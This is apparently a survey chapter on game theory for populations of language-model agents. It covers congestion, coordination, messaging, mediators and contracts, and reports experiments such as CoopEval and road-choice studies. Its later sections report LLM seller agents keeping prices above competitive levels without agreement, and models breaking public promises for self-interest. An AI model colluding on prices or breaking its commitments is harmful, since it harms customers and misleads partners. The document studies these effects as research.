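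The equation tracked the populations only loosely. Its predictions for each round correlated at 0.65 with the measured changes, even though the researchers had estimated the weights from the same runs. It also leaves out chance. When the shares start equal, it predicts that the largest Gemma model's label always wins, but that label won 78% of the time.

### When developers change the agents

In replicator dynamics, payoffs alone determine which strategies spread. But a developer may change an AI model to cut costs, comply with a law or stop an unwanted behaviour, regardless of the payoffs its old behaviour earned. Users may choose an agent for its price. Even when these choices depend on results, those may be sales or user ratings rather than payoffs in the game. A strategy can therefore become less common even if it earns more in the game.

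The equation also describes many small, independent changes. But most agents in a population may run on a few models, and one update to a model can change all the agents that run on it. Suppose 30% of agents use the better data format. If a developer whose model runs another 15% of the agents switches them to that format, the format's share rises to 45%, past the 40% threshold it needs to spread, and the other agents then have a reason to follow. An update can also make the better format decline. If 50% of agents use it and the same developer moves its 15% to the worse format, the better format's share falls to 35% and it begins to disappear.

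In the naming experiments, both agents always received the same payoff for a match, and no name had a higher payoff than another. The experiments therefore can't show how a population of language models would behave when its members benefit from different outcomes. They leave open whether models in different roles would specialise as the two-population model predicts, and which role would get the better payoff.

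## Sharing limited capacity

In the naming game, a letter became more useful as more agents chose it, whereas roads, servers and charging points become less useful to each user as more agents use them. In 1973, Robert Rosenthal analysed a broad class of such situations, which game theorists call congestion games. Each agent chooses one or more resources, and the payoff from using a resource depends only on how many agents use it. An agent's total payoff is the sum of the payoffs from the resources it uses.

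Suppose four drivers choose between two identical roads, and a road with n drivers takes 20 + 20n minutes. If all four take road A, each needs 100 minutes. If two take each road, everyone needs 60 minutes. The even split is an equilibrium because a driver who switched would be the third on the new road and need 80 minutes.

### Moving one at a time or all at once

Rosenthal proved that every congestion game has a pure equilibrium by tracking a single number, the potential. If ℓᵣ(j) is the cost of resource r when j agents use it, and nᵣ agents are using it now, the potential is

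Φ = Σ [ℓᵣ(1) + ℓᵣ(2) + … + ℓᵣ(nᵣ)],

where the sum runs over all resources. *Minimizing Rosenthal's Potential in Monotone Congestion Games* (2024) calls this an exact potential function, because when one agent moves, Φ changes by exactly as much as that agent's own cost.

With all four drivers on road A, Φ is 40 + 60 + 80 + 100 = 280. If one moves to road B, its time falls from 100 to 40 minutes and Φ falls by the same 60, to 220. If a second follows, its time falls from 80 to 60 and Φ falls to 200. No driver can then improve. In any congestion game, every improving move lowers Φ and there are only finitely many arrangements, so the moves must eventually end at an equilibrium. If each of n agents uses just one of m resources and always switches to its best option, reaching an equilibrium takes at most n²m moves, according to *On the Convergence Time of the Best Response Dynamics* (2008).

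*Semi Bandit Dynamics in Congestion Games* (2023) notes that the argument requires exactly one agent to move in each round. If all four drivers on road A see that road B is empty and switch together, they will all need 100 minutes again, and the next day they will all switch back. They can escape this cycle if some wait while the others switch, as in LoopBench.

### The price of anarchy

An equilibrium can still waste time. Suppose ten drivers choose between a wide road that always takes 10 minutes and a narrow one that takes as many minutes as it has drivers. If all ten take the narrow road, they need 100 minutes in total, and none gains by switching alone. If five took the wide road, they would need 10 minutes each, but the other five would need only 5, for a total of 75. The price of anarchy here is the total time in the worst equilibrium divided by the lowest possible total, which is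 100/75, or about 1.33. The limits on wasted value in the bidding and quantity games are bounds on the same kind of ratio.

Extra capacity can increase congestion. In Braess's paradox, this happens because a new fast link draws too many drivers onto the same stretches of road. *Inequality in Congestion Games with Learning Agents* (2026) reports that researchers have observed this in New York, Boston and Seoul.

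### Seven agents and three places

Many resources have a hard limit. Suppose seven agents share three places, and each independently enters with probability 3/7. Demand then averages exactly three, but it varies from round to round:

| Agents entering | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance | 2% | 10% | 24% | 29% | 35% |

Suppose seven agents share a resource with three places, and each independently enters with probability 3/7. Average demand equals capacity, but demand exceeds capacity in 35% of rounds and falls short of it in 36%. If the agents entered with probability 2/7 instead, overloads would fall to 11% of rounds, but average demand would fall to two.

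Agents that think alike make demand more erratic. Mori and Johnson (2026), in *Three AI-agents walk into a bar*, show that if N agents each enter with probability p and any two of their choices have correlation ρ, the variance of demand is

Np(1 − p)[1 + (N − 1)ρ].

If all seven agents always make the same choice, ρ is 1 and the variance is seven times as large as with independent choices. All seven enter in 43% of rounds and none enter in the rest, so demand is never between one and three.

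### When more sophisticated agents do worse

Johnson (2026), in *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes*, had seven agents compete for one to six places over 500 rounds. They ran on six small models from the GPT-2, OPT and Pythia families (124 to 410 million parameters), which a device could run offline. Each model predicted the next demand figure from recent ones, and a program turned this into a probability f that there would be room. The agent then entered with probability

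pf + (1 − p)(1 − f),

where p is its disposition. At p = 1, an agent follows the forecast and tends to enter when it expects room. At p = 0, it does the opposite. Agents scored 1 for entering when there was room or staying out when there was an overload, and −1 otherwise.

Johnson varied whether the models differed ("nature"), whether agents adjusted their dispositions based on their results ("nurture"), whether they formed groups ("culture"), and how many places there were. With fewer than four places, the simplest population caused the fewest overloads. Identical models that learned caused the most, and different models that learned also did badly. With four or more places, different models that learned did best, and their overloads almost disappeared once there were places for more than 60% of the agents. Sophistication began to reduce overloads instead of increasing them when there were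 places for about half the agents. Johnson found the same crossover with 11 and 15 agents.

The groups help explain this ratio. The seven agents usually split into two groups of three, one following the forecast and one opposing it, with one agent on its own. Three agents that enter together overload two places but fit into four. Grouping reduced overloads when places were scarce, because the split kept all seven agents from entering at once, but increased them when places were plentiful, because agents in a group still moved together. With 15 agents, grouping lowered the overload rate by 11.9 percentage points at six places and raised it by 8.9 points at ten.

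These results are weaker evidence about intelligence than the title suggests. Johnson calculated the results for his simplest population by assuming that every agent tossed a coin weighted to match capacity. He advises cities with few chargers to run identical, cheap software in electric cars, but this would work only if the software randomised with the right probability. He also wrote the rules for forming groups, so it is unclear whether agents would form groups unaided.

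Johnson also reports that some agents benefited from scarcity. With one place available, agents in the grouped population that followed the forecast won 84% of rounds, even though the system overloaded in 92%. But entering scores a point only when there is no overload, so at least about nine in ten of those wins came from staying out, and these agents rarely got the resource.

Mori and Johnson tested larger models with three or four agents and one or two places. With four agents and two places, GPT-4 Turbo, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 overloaded the system in 72.5% of rounds, compared with 53.8% for GPT-3.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude 3 Haiku. If each agent entered at random half the time, overloads would occur in 31.25% of rounds. Johnson cites this as evidence that more capable models do worse, but Mori and Johnson acknowledge that the 43 runs also differed in their personality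 prompts and in how the researchers added randomness. Three agents sharing one place overloaded it in 25% of rounds when all were prompted to be cautious and in 89% when all were prompted to be optimistic.

The random benchmark is also not what self-interested agents should do under this scoring. With four agents and two places, entering scores a point if at most one other agent enters, and staying out scores a point only if all three others do. If all agents use the same probability p, they are in equilibrium when

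(1 − p)³ + 3p(1 − p)² = p³,

which gives p ≈ 0.65 and an overload in 57% of rounds. The smaller models were close to this figure, and only the larger ones clearly exceeded it.

Mori and Johnson sorted their 154 agents into three behavioural types. "Opportunistic" agents (48%) tried to enter in 85% of rounds, "aggressive" ones (27%) in 59%, and "conservative" ones (25%) in 20%. Some of these results are hard to reconcile. With two places, an overload happens only when at least three of the four agents try to enter, so at a 72.5% overload rate the average agent must have contributed to an overload in at least 54% of rounds. Yet Mori and Johnson classed 19 of the 20 agents from their four-agent runs with large models as aggressive, and aggressive agents contributed to an overload in only 21% of rounds on average.

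### From seven agents to hundreds

Results from such small populations may not apply to large ones. The table compares seven agents sharing three places with 700 agents sharing 300 places, when each agent enters with probability 3/7. It shows how much demand typically varies, measured as the standard deviation of demand divided by capacity.

| Population | Independent choices | Correlation of 0.1 |
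|---|---|---|
| 7 agents, 3 places | 44% | 55% |
| 700 agents, 300 places | 4% | 37% |

If the 700 agents choose independently, nearly half of all rounds have an overload, usually a small one. Adding 30 places would cut overloads to about 1% of rounds. If the agents' choices are even slightly correlated, demand still varies widely and 30 extra places prevent few overloads. Correlation therefore matters much more in a large population than among seven agents, where it is hard to notice because demand varies widely even without it.

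Johnson's crossover at 0.5 may not hold for large populations either, because it fits a population that splits into two similar halves, and a large one might form many smaller groups. Johnson notes that extremely large populations remain untested. One obstacle is cost, which *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (2026) reduces by asking each model once for a strategy, written as a program, instead of querying it every round.

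### A warning that crowded one road

*Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it* (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, 2026) studied 50 copies of GPT-5.4 mini that each chose between two roads for 60 rounds. A road took 20 + 80n/N minutes when n of the N drivers chose it, the same rule as in the four-driver example. The average journey takes 60 minutes if the drivers split evenly and 60.8 minutes if each driver chooses by an independent coin toss. Each agent saw its own last five journeys and, in three of the four conditions, a message sent to everyone.

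| Daily message | Average time | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| None | 96 min | Nearly all agents switched roads every day |
| Yesterday's time on each road | 71 min | The swings shrank |
| Tip naming yesterday's emptier road | 64 min | The roads stayed near balance |
| Tip, with a warning that others may follow it | 95 min | About 96% of agents used the same road |

Without a message, the agents behaved like the four drivers who all react at once. With the warning, they expected others to move to the emptier road, so they stayed on the crowded one. When 47 agents used one road and 3 used the other, the trip on the crowded road took 95 minutes. An agent that switched alone would have taken 26. The jam was therefore not an equilibrium, so the price of anarchy can't explain it. None of the ten runs recovered when they were extended to 100 rounds.

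The warning did harm because everyone received it. In groups of 20, the average time was 71 minutes when no agents were warned, 95 when all were, and 65 when five were warned while the other 15 saw yesterday's times.

The effect varied between models. The warning added only about 3 minutes for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 5 for Gemini 3.5 Flash. Under the warning, GPT-5.4 mini averaged 70 to 75 minutes with reasoning and 92 without. But GPT-6 Luna, at its default reasoning setting, jammed one road even when given only the tip. All the prompts included an instruction to consider how others might react, which may have encouraged agents to second-guess the tip.

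People did much better, with twelve groups of 20 averaging 62 minutes whether they saw yesterday's times or the tip and warning. Their habits also varied much more than the agents' did. Some people consistently took the emptier road and others consistently avoided it, which may have kept the roads balanced.

Ezaki and colleagues then mixed people and agents in groups of 20, all of whom saw the tip and warning.

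| Agents in the group | People's average | Agents' average | Group average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 61 min | 61 min | 61 min |
| 10 | 57 min | 67 min | 62 min |
| 15 | 44 min | 80 min | 71 min |

In groups with 15 agents, people learned to use the road the agents avoided, and by the last ten rounds they chose it 95% of the time. They gained at the agents' expense. If those agents had been driving for clients, the clients would have spent almost twice as long on the road as people who chose for themselves. The group average of 71 minutes does not show this difference.

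### Giving each agent different information

The same researchers found that shared good news can also cause crowding. In Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026), *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity*, nine agents each had one job left and one round to finish it. Server A had room for six jobs and server B for two. A status report still listed A as down, but every agent saw a record showing that A had just completed a job.

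Copies of GPT-6 Luna, GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Haiku 5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5 sent almost every request to the larger server, A, so they finished about six jobs when eight were possible. Copies of Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite favoured the smaller server and finished 4.9. If each agent had independently chosen A with probability 0.74, they would have averaged 7.4 jobs.

Adding a different random number to each agent's prompt, with no instruction on how to use it, raised the average to 7.4 for both Sol and Gemini. To check that the differences mattered, the researchers used the same set of numbers in two ways. When all nine agents in a group saw the same number, Sol finished 5.1 jobs and Gemini 5.5. When each agent saw a different number, both finished 7.25, even though the overall share of requests going to A barely changed. Sol seems to have made up its own rule. In one test, it never chose B with a number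 below 0.7 but usually did with a higher one. Haiku ignored the numbers and Luna barely used them, so an operator can't rely on this method for every model.

Agents can do worse at sharing limited capacity when they see more of what others have done. *Steering Emergent Behavior in Multi-Agent LLM Systems via Information Networks* (Ilami and Heydari, 2026) varied how much ten copies of a small Qwen model saw of each other's past choices. In a game about a bar that is pleasant only when uncrowded, total payoffs tended to fall as the agents saw more.

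### Taking turns with electricity

Perera, de Nijs and Garcia (2026), in *Hybrid Human-Agent Social Dilemmas in Energy Markets*, describe two households that each run an appliance for ten hours and prefer the same half of the day. If both run it then, the extra demand raises the price and each pays $500. If one moves to the other half, each pays $250, but the one that moved also bears $300 of inconvenience. The move lowers the total cost from $1,000 to $800 but raises the moving household's own cost from $500 to $550, so neither wants to move.

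If the households take turns moving, each averages $400 a day. A household then loses $50 on the day it moves and saves $250 the next day. As in the bug-report game, the threshold for δ is cost divided by benefit, so taking turns can be an equilibrium if δ is above 50/250, or 0.2.

But agents don't necessarily find this equilibrium. In simulations with a threshold of 0.5, populations that followed replicator dynamics mostly stayed in the crowded slot at δ = 0.51, while more of them took turns at δ = 0.95. The populations took turns even at δ = 0.51 when agents received an internal bonus for giving up some of their own advantage if this went with lower costs for themselves and others.

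The bonus also helped when only one of the two populations had it, but the other population gained more when δ was low. At δ = 0.51, an agent that moves first and then alternates reduces its own discounted cost by less than 1% and its partner's by about half. An owner who adopts such an agent early may therefore mostly benefit those who haven't. These results come from mathematical populations and simple learning agents, so language models may behave differently. In *Draining the Energy Commons* (2026), language-model agents each tried to keep their own electricity running and overdrew a shared reserve, even though conditions allowed sustainable use.

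### When different payoffs ease crowding

Different payoffs help most when agents want different slots. If one household preferred the other half of the day, both could run their appliances at their favourite time for $250 each, without taking turns. Different payoffs can also help when both want the same slot but one minds moving much less. If moving cost one household only $100 in inconvenience, it would move by itself, for a total cost of $350 instead of $500.

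Differences in agents' payoffs can make an equilibrium harder to reach. Fixed personal penalties, such as inconvenience, don't cause this problem, because Rosenthal's argument still holds when they are added to the potential. But if crowding hurts some agents more than others, agents can cycle forever even when they move one at a time. *On the Convergence Time of the Best Response Dynamics* shows that agents that each use one resource will eventually reach an equilibrium if they move in random order, though this can take an extremely long time.

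Unequal ability to pay doesn't by itself spread demand across slots. If one household is richer but both lose $300 by moving, both still choose the same slot. Selling the slot would end the crowding, but the richer household could outbid the other even if the other needed it more. *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* includes a similar bidding game, in which a higher bid buys a larger share but adds no capacity. The richer household could instead pay the other to move, and any payment between $50 and $250 a day would leave both better off than sharing the crowded slot.

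## Messages, mediators and contracts

A household that accepts money to run its appliance at a worse time could take the money without changing the time. Whether such a deal works depends on how firmly it binds the two sides. Ways of making deals range from messages, which bind nobody, to contracts, which change the payoffs.

### Messages

*Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (2026) describes cheap talk as communication that doesn't directly reduce the speaker's payoff or commit them to anything. It can be informative if the agents' interests are similar enough, but there is always an equilibrium in which the messages mean nothing and everyone ignores them.

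An announced plan is most credible if it passes two tests. The speaker would carry it out if its partner believed it, and the speaker would want to be believed only if it meant to carry it out. In the football and ballet game, "I'm going to football" passes both. If B believes A and goes to football, A does best by going too. If A secretly planned to go to the ballet, it would not want B to believe the message, because both would then get nothing.

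In the Stag Hunt with the query, a promise to make the query passes only the first test. If B makes the query, A earns 0.55 by keeping its promise and 0.50 by breaking it. But an agent that intends to work locally also earns more if its partner makes the query (0.50 instead of 0.35), so it would send the same message. In the bug-report game, a promise to cooperate fails both tests. If B cooperates, A earns more by defecting, and A wants B to cooperate whatever A plans to do. *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (2026) reports that frontier models easily break public promises out of self-interest.

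Messages can only partly resolve a conflict over which equilibrium to choose. If only A can speak, it announces football and gets its favourite. The economist Joseph Farrell (1987) studied simultaneous announcements by firms deciding whether to enter a market. Suppose the couple follow their announcements if these match, and otherwise randomise as if nobody had spoken. In equilibrium, each announces its own favourite 67% of the time. They match in 71% of rounds, compared with 48% without messages, and each earns 6.1 on average instead of 4.1. Further rounds of announcements bring the average closer to 7 but never above it, while a shared coin toss gives 8.5.

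### One-word messages and corrupted reports

*Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents* (Madmoun and Lahlou, 2025) reports a pilot study in which four language models played a Stag Hunt. Each earned 10 if all four hunted stag. Otherwise, stag hunters got 0 and hare hunters got 3, so an agent should hunt stag only if it is at least 67% sure that each partner will too. In some games, every agent first sent the group one word.

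| Group | Cooperation without messages | Cooperation with messages |
|---|---|---|
| Four different models | 0% | 48.3% |
| Two pairs from the same families | 52.2% | 50.0% |

The word "stag" made up 73% of messages in cooperative rounds. Vaguer words such as "together" worked less well, because they didn't name an action.

The mixed groups' result fits what theory would predict for agents that want the same outcome but doubt each other. The paired groups' result is harder to interpret. With messages, they averaged 30 points over three rounds, which is possible only if everyone always hunted stag, yet the reported cooperation rate is 50%. The paper also doesn't report how many games the pilot included.

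Messages help less if agents can't rely on them. Liu, Dalton and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Be Careful Who You Trust* with seven models, using groups of up to five copies of the same model. The agents chose in turn, and each saw the reported choices of earlier agents. A program secretly reversed some agents' choices, so that "stag" became "hare" in both the report and the game.

In groups of five that needed three stag hunters, the hunt succeeded 97% of the time with one corrupted agent and 12% with four. With four corrupted agents, the agents' original choices would have succeeded 78% of the time, so most of the drop came directly from a program reversing those choices. If it reverses three of five choices, even a unanimous decision to hunt stag leaves only two stag hunters.

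The reports also seem to have influenced the agents. An honest agent was about 50 percentage points more likely to choose stag if all the earlier reports were "stag" than if none were. The damage from false reports alone is unknown, because the program always changed the action along with the report.

### Reputation

Reputation can discourage defection when agents change partners, but only if future partners can see a record of past actions. If future partners learn of each defection with some probability and then always defect against the defector, the threshold for δ is the same as when a single partner notices defections with that probability.

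Punishing a defector can damage the punisher's own record. If agent A defects against a known defector, A's next partner may see only that A defected. One solution is to lower an agent's standing for defecting only if its partner was in good standing at the time. The record must then show who the partner was and how that partner earned its standing, which depends on the partner's own earlier partners.

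Unequal payoffs make reputation less effective at sustaining cooperation, just as they do repetition. If writing a report lowers A's payoff by 1 and B's by 2, B would still defect at δ = 1/2 and accept the bad reputation.

### Mediators

A mediator is a third party that chooses actions for the agents that delegate to it. In the bug-report game, it could announce that if both agents delegate, it will cooperate for both, and if only one does, it will defect for that agent.

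| | B: delegate | B: cooperate | B: defect |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: delegate | 2, 2 | 3, −1 | 0, 0 |
| A: cooperate | −1, 3 | 2, 2 | −1, 3 |
| A: defect | 0, 0 | 3, −1 | 0, 0 |

A's payoff from delegating is always at least as high as from defecting, and it is 2 higher if B also delegates. A therefore risks nothing by delegating, even in a single round. Mutual defection is still an equilibrium, because an agent that delegates alone gains nothing. The mediator must know who has delegated and have the power to act for them, and the agents must trust it to follow its plan.

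Unequal payoffs don't make a mediator less effective as long as both agents gain from cooperating. With costs of 1 for A and 2 for B, delegating gives A 2 and B 1, and neither has to be patient. But a mediator can only choose among the outcomes the game already offers. Suppose B's reports cost it 4 and save A 6, while A's reports cost it 1 and save B 3. Full cooperation gives A 5 and B −1, so B won't delegate. The mediator could have B report only half its bugs, which would give A 2 and B 1. If A could pay B 2 instead, B could report every bug, and A would earn 3 and B 1.

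### Contracts

A contract attaches payments to actions or results. Suppose the agents in the original bug-report game, where each has a cost of 1, sign a contract that makes a defector pay its partner 2 points.

| | B: cooperate | B: defect |
|---|---|---|
| A: cooperate | 2, 2 | 1, 1 |
| A: defect | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |

If B defects while A cooperates, B's payoff falls from 3 to 1 and A's rises from −1 to 1. If both defect, the payments cancel out. Each agent now earns 1 more by cooperating, whatever the other does. Without the contract, an agent gains 1 by defecting, so any penalty above 1 would work. With costs of 1 and 2, B gains 2 by defecting, so the penalty must be above 2.

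This calculation assumes that someone can tell who defected. Suppose an evaluator detects a defection with probability q but wrongly accuses a cooperator with probability e. Defecting then raises an agent's expected penalty by (q − e) times the full penalty, so in the original game the full penalty must be above 1/(q − e). This threshold is 1.25 when q = 90% and e = 10%, and 5 when q = 60% and e = 40%. No penalty can deter defection if the evaluator does no better than chance.

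*Teaming Up with AI* (Immorlica and Talgam-Cohen, 2026) discusses this problem for people who hire AI agents. The customer can't see how much effort an agent makes, and checking the result is costly and imprecise. In one experiment the paper describes, a provider could save money by secretly using a weaker model. The best contract paid $0.03 for a long answer without further checks. It had a stronger model check short answers and paid $0.47 for each good one. This left the customer 14% better off than under the best contract that didn't adapt its checks to the answer. The researchers calculated these payments for a provider that maximises profit, so the experiment doesn't show how real providers would respond.

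Someone must also be able to collect the penalty. An agent with only 0.5 points to lose has little reason to fear a penalty of 2, so a platform could require a deposit before the game starts.

### Comparing the devices in CoopEval

Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CoopEval*, compared repetition, reputation, mediators and contracts. They left out cheap talk because defection remains the better choice after any message. The agents played four social dilemmas:

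- a Prisoner's Dilemma, with 2 each for mutual cooperation and 1 each for mutual defection;
- a public goods game, in which three players could contribute to a pool that grew by half and was then shared equally;
- the Traveler's Dilemma, in which two sellers each name a price from 2 to 5, and the cheaper one gains at the other's expense, so each wants to undercut the other until both charge 2;
- a Trust Game, in which an investor decides whether to entrust more money to a business, and the business decides whether to share the returns.

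They tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B, and Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning. The models played in every combination, with three trials of each, and made over 50,000 decisions. They told every agent in its prompt to maximise its own points.

With repetition, agents kept the same partner. With reputation, they changed partners every round and saw the new partner's recent record and, in one version, the records of that partner's earlier partners. In both cases, each round had an 80% chance of being followed by another. For mediators and contracts, each agent proposed a design, and the agents voted to choose one. They then decided whether to use the winning design, by delegating to the mediator or accepting the contract.

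In theory, all the devices can support full cooperation in these games. The table shows how they did in practice, using the paper's average payoffs rescaled so that 0 is universal defection and 1 is full cooperation.

| Device | Prisoner's Dilemma | Public goods | Traveler's Dilemma | Trust | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.07 |
| Reputation, longer record | 0.36 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.43 | 0.23 |
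| Reputation, partner only | 0.41 | 0.17 | 0.04 | 0.67 | 0.32 |
| Repetition | 0.77 | 0.33 | 0.36 | 0.89 | 0.59 |
| Mediator | 0.83 | 0.47 | 0.67 | 0.81 | 0.70 |
| Contract | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.71 | 0.78 | 0.80 |

Without a device, every model except the older GPT-4o almost always defected. This included the two models that ran without reasoning, so reasoning alone can't explain defection.

Contracts and mediators probably did best because they made the final decision simple. The group needed only one good proposal, and the agents then had to recognise that delegating or cooperating gave them a higher payoff. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, 81% of the proposed contracts made cooperation at least as good as defection whatever the partner did. Mediators scored lower than contracts partly because GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B often failed to delegate, even when it was in their interest.

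Cooperation dropped sharply when partners changed. In the public goods game and the Traveler's Dilemma, all the models except Gemini defected in 50 to 100% of their first rounds under reputation, which gave many agents a bad record from the start. The models then defected 80 to 100% of the time against partners that had just defected. But they also cooperated less with an agent that had just cooperated than with one that had no history. Their reasoning mentioned uncertainty about the other players in 58% of cases. The longer record made results worse, and in *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure*, Tewolde suggests that the additional history may have been clutter. He also warns that the ranking applies only to these particular versions of the devices. Reputation might work better if the agents first agreed on how to judge a record.

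The order was almost exactly reversed in a Stag Hunt added for comparison. The maximum payoff was 5, and agents averaged 4.96 with the shorter reputation record, 4.79 with repetition, 4.71 with a mediator and 4.33 with a contract. Without a device, they averaged 3.67. When the same outcome is best for every agent, a simple record may be enough evidence that the others will cooperate, while a contract gives weaker models more to misinterpret.

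Tewolde and colleagues also used replicator dynamics to test what would happen if users moved to the models that earned the most. Without a device, the average score fell from 0.07 to 0.02 as GPT-4o disappeared. With repetition, it rose from 0.59 to 0.99, and with mediators and contracts it reached 1.00. They couldn't run this test for reputation. Selection therefore favoured cooperation under each of these three devices. But replicator dynamics can't introduce new strategies, so the test doesn't show what would happen if someone built an agent to exploit the device. *When Agents Lie* (2026) also notes that the benchmark measures whether agents cooperate but not whether they keep their stated commitments.

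### Agreeing on terms and telling the truth about costs

A contract can make both agents better off cooperating, but they may still disagree about its terms. With costs of 1 and 2, cooperation gives A 2 and B 1. If a platform enforces the contract, A could pay B anything up to 2, or B could pay A up to 1, and neither would be worse off than under mutual defection. In the repeated game with δ = 1/2, only a payment of exactly 0.5 worked. Enforcement therefore makes many more agreements possible, which gives the agents more room to disagree about which one to choose.

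CoopEval's voting usually settled such disagreements. In most settings, at least one proposal won every participant's approval 70 to 90% of the time. Contracts in the Trust Game were one of two exceptions. The Trust Game was the only one of the four dilemmas in which the players had different positions, and the only one in which repetition beat both mediators and contracts. A contract in this game has to treat the players differently, because only the business is tempted to betray its partner. Most models' proposals for it made cooperation stable only 50 to 67% of the time. With just one such game, we can't tell whether different positions generally cause this problem.

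Accepting a contract doesn't guarantee a fair share either. In the public goods game with contracts, Claude Sonnet 4.5 earned an average payoff of 0.85, less than the 1 it would have earned if everyone had defected. Qwen3-30B averaged 1.78, more than the 1.5 it would have earned if everyone had cooperated. These averages are uncertain because payoffs varied widely between trials.

In CoopEval, every agent knew the payoffs. If agents know only their own costs, they can gain by misstating them. Suppose a contract between A and B sets a payment that would equalize their gains, based on the costs they report. If both are honest, A pays B 0.5 and each earns 1.5. If B claims a cost of 2.8 instead of 2, the payment rises to 0.9, so B earns 1.9 and A earns 1.1. A has the same reason to exaggerate. If both claim costs above 3, the contract appears to create no gain and they won't sign it, although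 it would raise their joint payoff by 3.

Better bargaining rules can't completely solve this problem. Suppose A wants to buy a report from B. A's value for it and B's cost are each equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, and each agent knows only its own number. They name prices at the same time and trade at the midpoint if A offers at least what B asks. In the standard equilibrium, A offers less than its value and B usually asks for more than its cost, so they trade only if the value exceeds the cost by at least 0.25. They miss 44% of the trades that would benefit both. Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved in 1983 that, in this example, no voluntary procedure without outside money can produce a larger total gain on average.

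An operator can limit false claims about costs by basing contracts on costs it can measure, such as computing time. It has less protection when only an agent's owner knows the cost, such as the loss from a delayed job.

### When outsiders pay for cooperation

These devices help the agents that use them, but the gains may come at someone else's expense. In CoopEval's Traveler's Dilemma, full cooperation means both sellers charge 5 instead of 2. The benchmark gives this outcome a perfect score, but in a real market the sellers would be a cartel, and their customers would pay more than twice as much. Likewise, when two bidders agree to bid low, the money they save comes out of the seller's revenue.

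Tewolde and colleagues acknowledge this danger and advise caution in using their results. To judge whether a device is beneficial, an operator has to count its effects on customers and others outside the agreement as well as the agents' payoffs. This matters more as the devices become more effective, because the same penalty that stops an agent from withholding bug reports can stop a seller from lowering its price.

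A platform can refuse to enforce a price-fixing contract or to run a mediator that raises prices. It has no such control when sellers collude through repeated interaction, because they can punish price cuts without outside help.

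## What deployed agents have been seen to do

### Pricing before language models

Sellers let software set their prices long before language models existed. Assad, Clark, Ershov and Xu (2024) studied the effect at petrol stations in Germany. They didn't know which stations used pricing algorithms, so they inferred it from sudden changes in how a station set its prices. Their main result, as cited by Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, was that the algorithms raised profit margins only where all local competitors had adopted them, a gain for those stations at their customers' expense.

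Calvano, Calzolari, Denicolò and Pastorello (2020) had already shown in simulations that sellers can learn to keep prices high without a plan. Their sellers used Q-learning, an algorithm that estimates by trial and error how much each price will earn over time. The sellers learned to charge more than the competitive price, at which neither could gain in a single round by changing its own price. They responded to price cuts with several rounds of low prices. Economists call this collusion, even though the sellers never agreed to anything. The sellers still colluded when their costs differed.

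### Language models as sellers

In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) put LLM agents in the same simulated market. Two agents each sell a product that costs 1 to make, and customers can buy either product or neither. The agents set prices simultaneously in each of 300 rounds and are prompted to maximise long-run profit. They see each other's past prices but can't exchange messages.

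The table follows from the paper's demand formula. The buyers' gain is what their purchases are worth to them beyond the price they pay.

| Price charged by both | Sellers' joint profit | Buyers' gain | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.47 (competitive) | 44.6 | 71.5 | 116.1 |
| 1.92 (best for the sellers) | 67.5 | 32.7 | 100.2 |

If the sellers coordinate on the higher price, they gain a total of 22.9 and the buyers lose 38.8, so the market as a whole is worse off.

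The higher price is also fairly easy to sustain. A seller that undercuts a rival charging 1.92 can earn about 41.2 in one round, compared with 33.7 if it keeps its price up. After both return to the competitive price, it earns 22.3 per round. Keeping the price up is therefore more profitable if the seller's discount factor δ is at least 0.39. Patient sellers have a δ well above this threshold, which may explain why moderate differences in cost didn't end collusion in the earlier simulations. Unequal costs matter when they push one seller's threshold above its δ, as they did in the bug-report game.

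GPT-4 agents charged more than the competitive price under two different prompts, neither of which mentioned collusion. Under the prompt with an instruction not to do anything that would undermine profitability, they earned close to the highest possible joint profit. Prices were lower under the other prompt, which included a statement that a seller usually sells more by charging less than its competitor. The agents kept prices high partly to avoid a price war, and an agent charged more when the researchers replaced its notes with a sentence about avoiding price wars. In February 2026 the researchers repeated the experiment with GPT-5.2, using the prompt that had led to the highest prices, and the average price was 1.79.

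Making the sellers unequal didn't restore competition. When one had a better product, it earned more than its rival, but both still charged more than their competitive prices. When the sellers had different prompts, the one whose prompt mentioned undercutting charged less than its rival and earned more.

### Which differences weaken collusion

Keppo and colleagues tested other differences between agents based on DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight reasoning model. They instructed patient agents to maximise profit over a long horizon and short-sighted agents to maximise it over a short one.

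| Sellers | Price above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two patient agents | 22% |
| Two patient agents, one on a larger model | 21% |
| One patient, one short-sighted | 10% |
| One with more data on past prices | 7% |
| One patient agent, one Q-learning program that keeps adapting | 8% |
| Two short-sighted agents | about 0% |

Differences in patience, which change agents' incentives, halved the price increase. Model size affects only ability, and agents of different sizes took longer to settle but reached nearly the same price as agents of equal size. The larger model set the high price and the smaller one followed. More sellers eventually restored competition, with prices falling from 36% above the competitive level with three patient agents to 11% with four and 3% with five.

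The result on patience may depend on the wording of the prompt. When Fish and colleagues told their agents that earlier profit was always preferable to later profit, the average price was 1.685, compared with 1.689 without that instruction. Telling a language model in general terms to prefer earlier profit may influence it less than giving it an explicit horizon.

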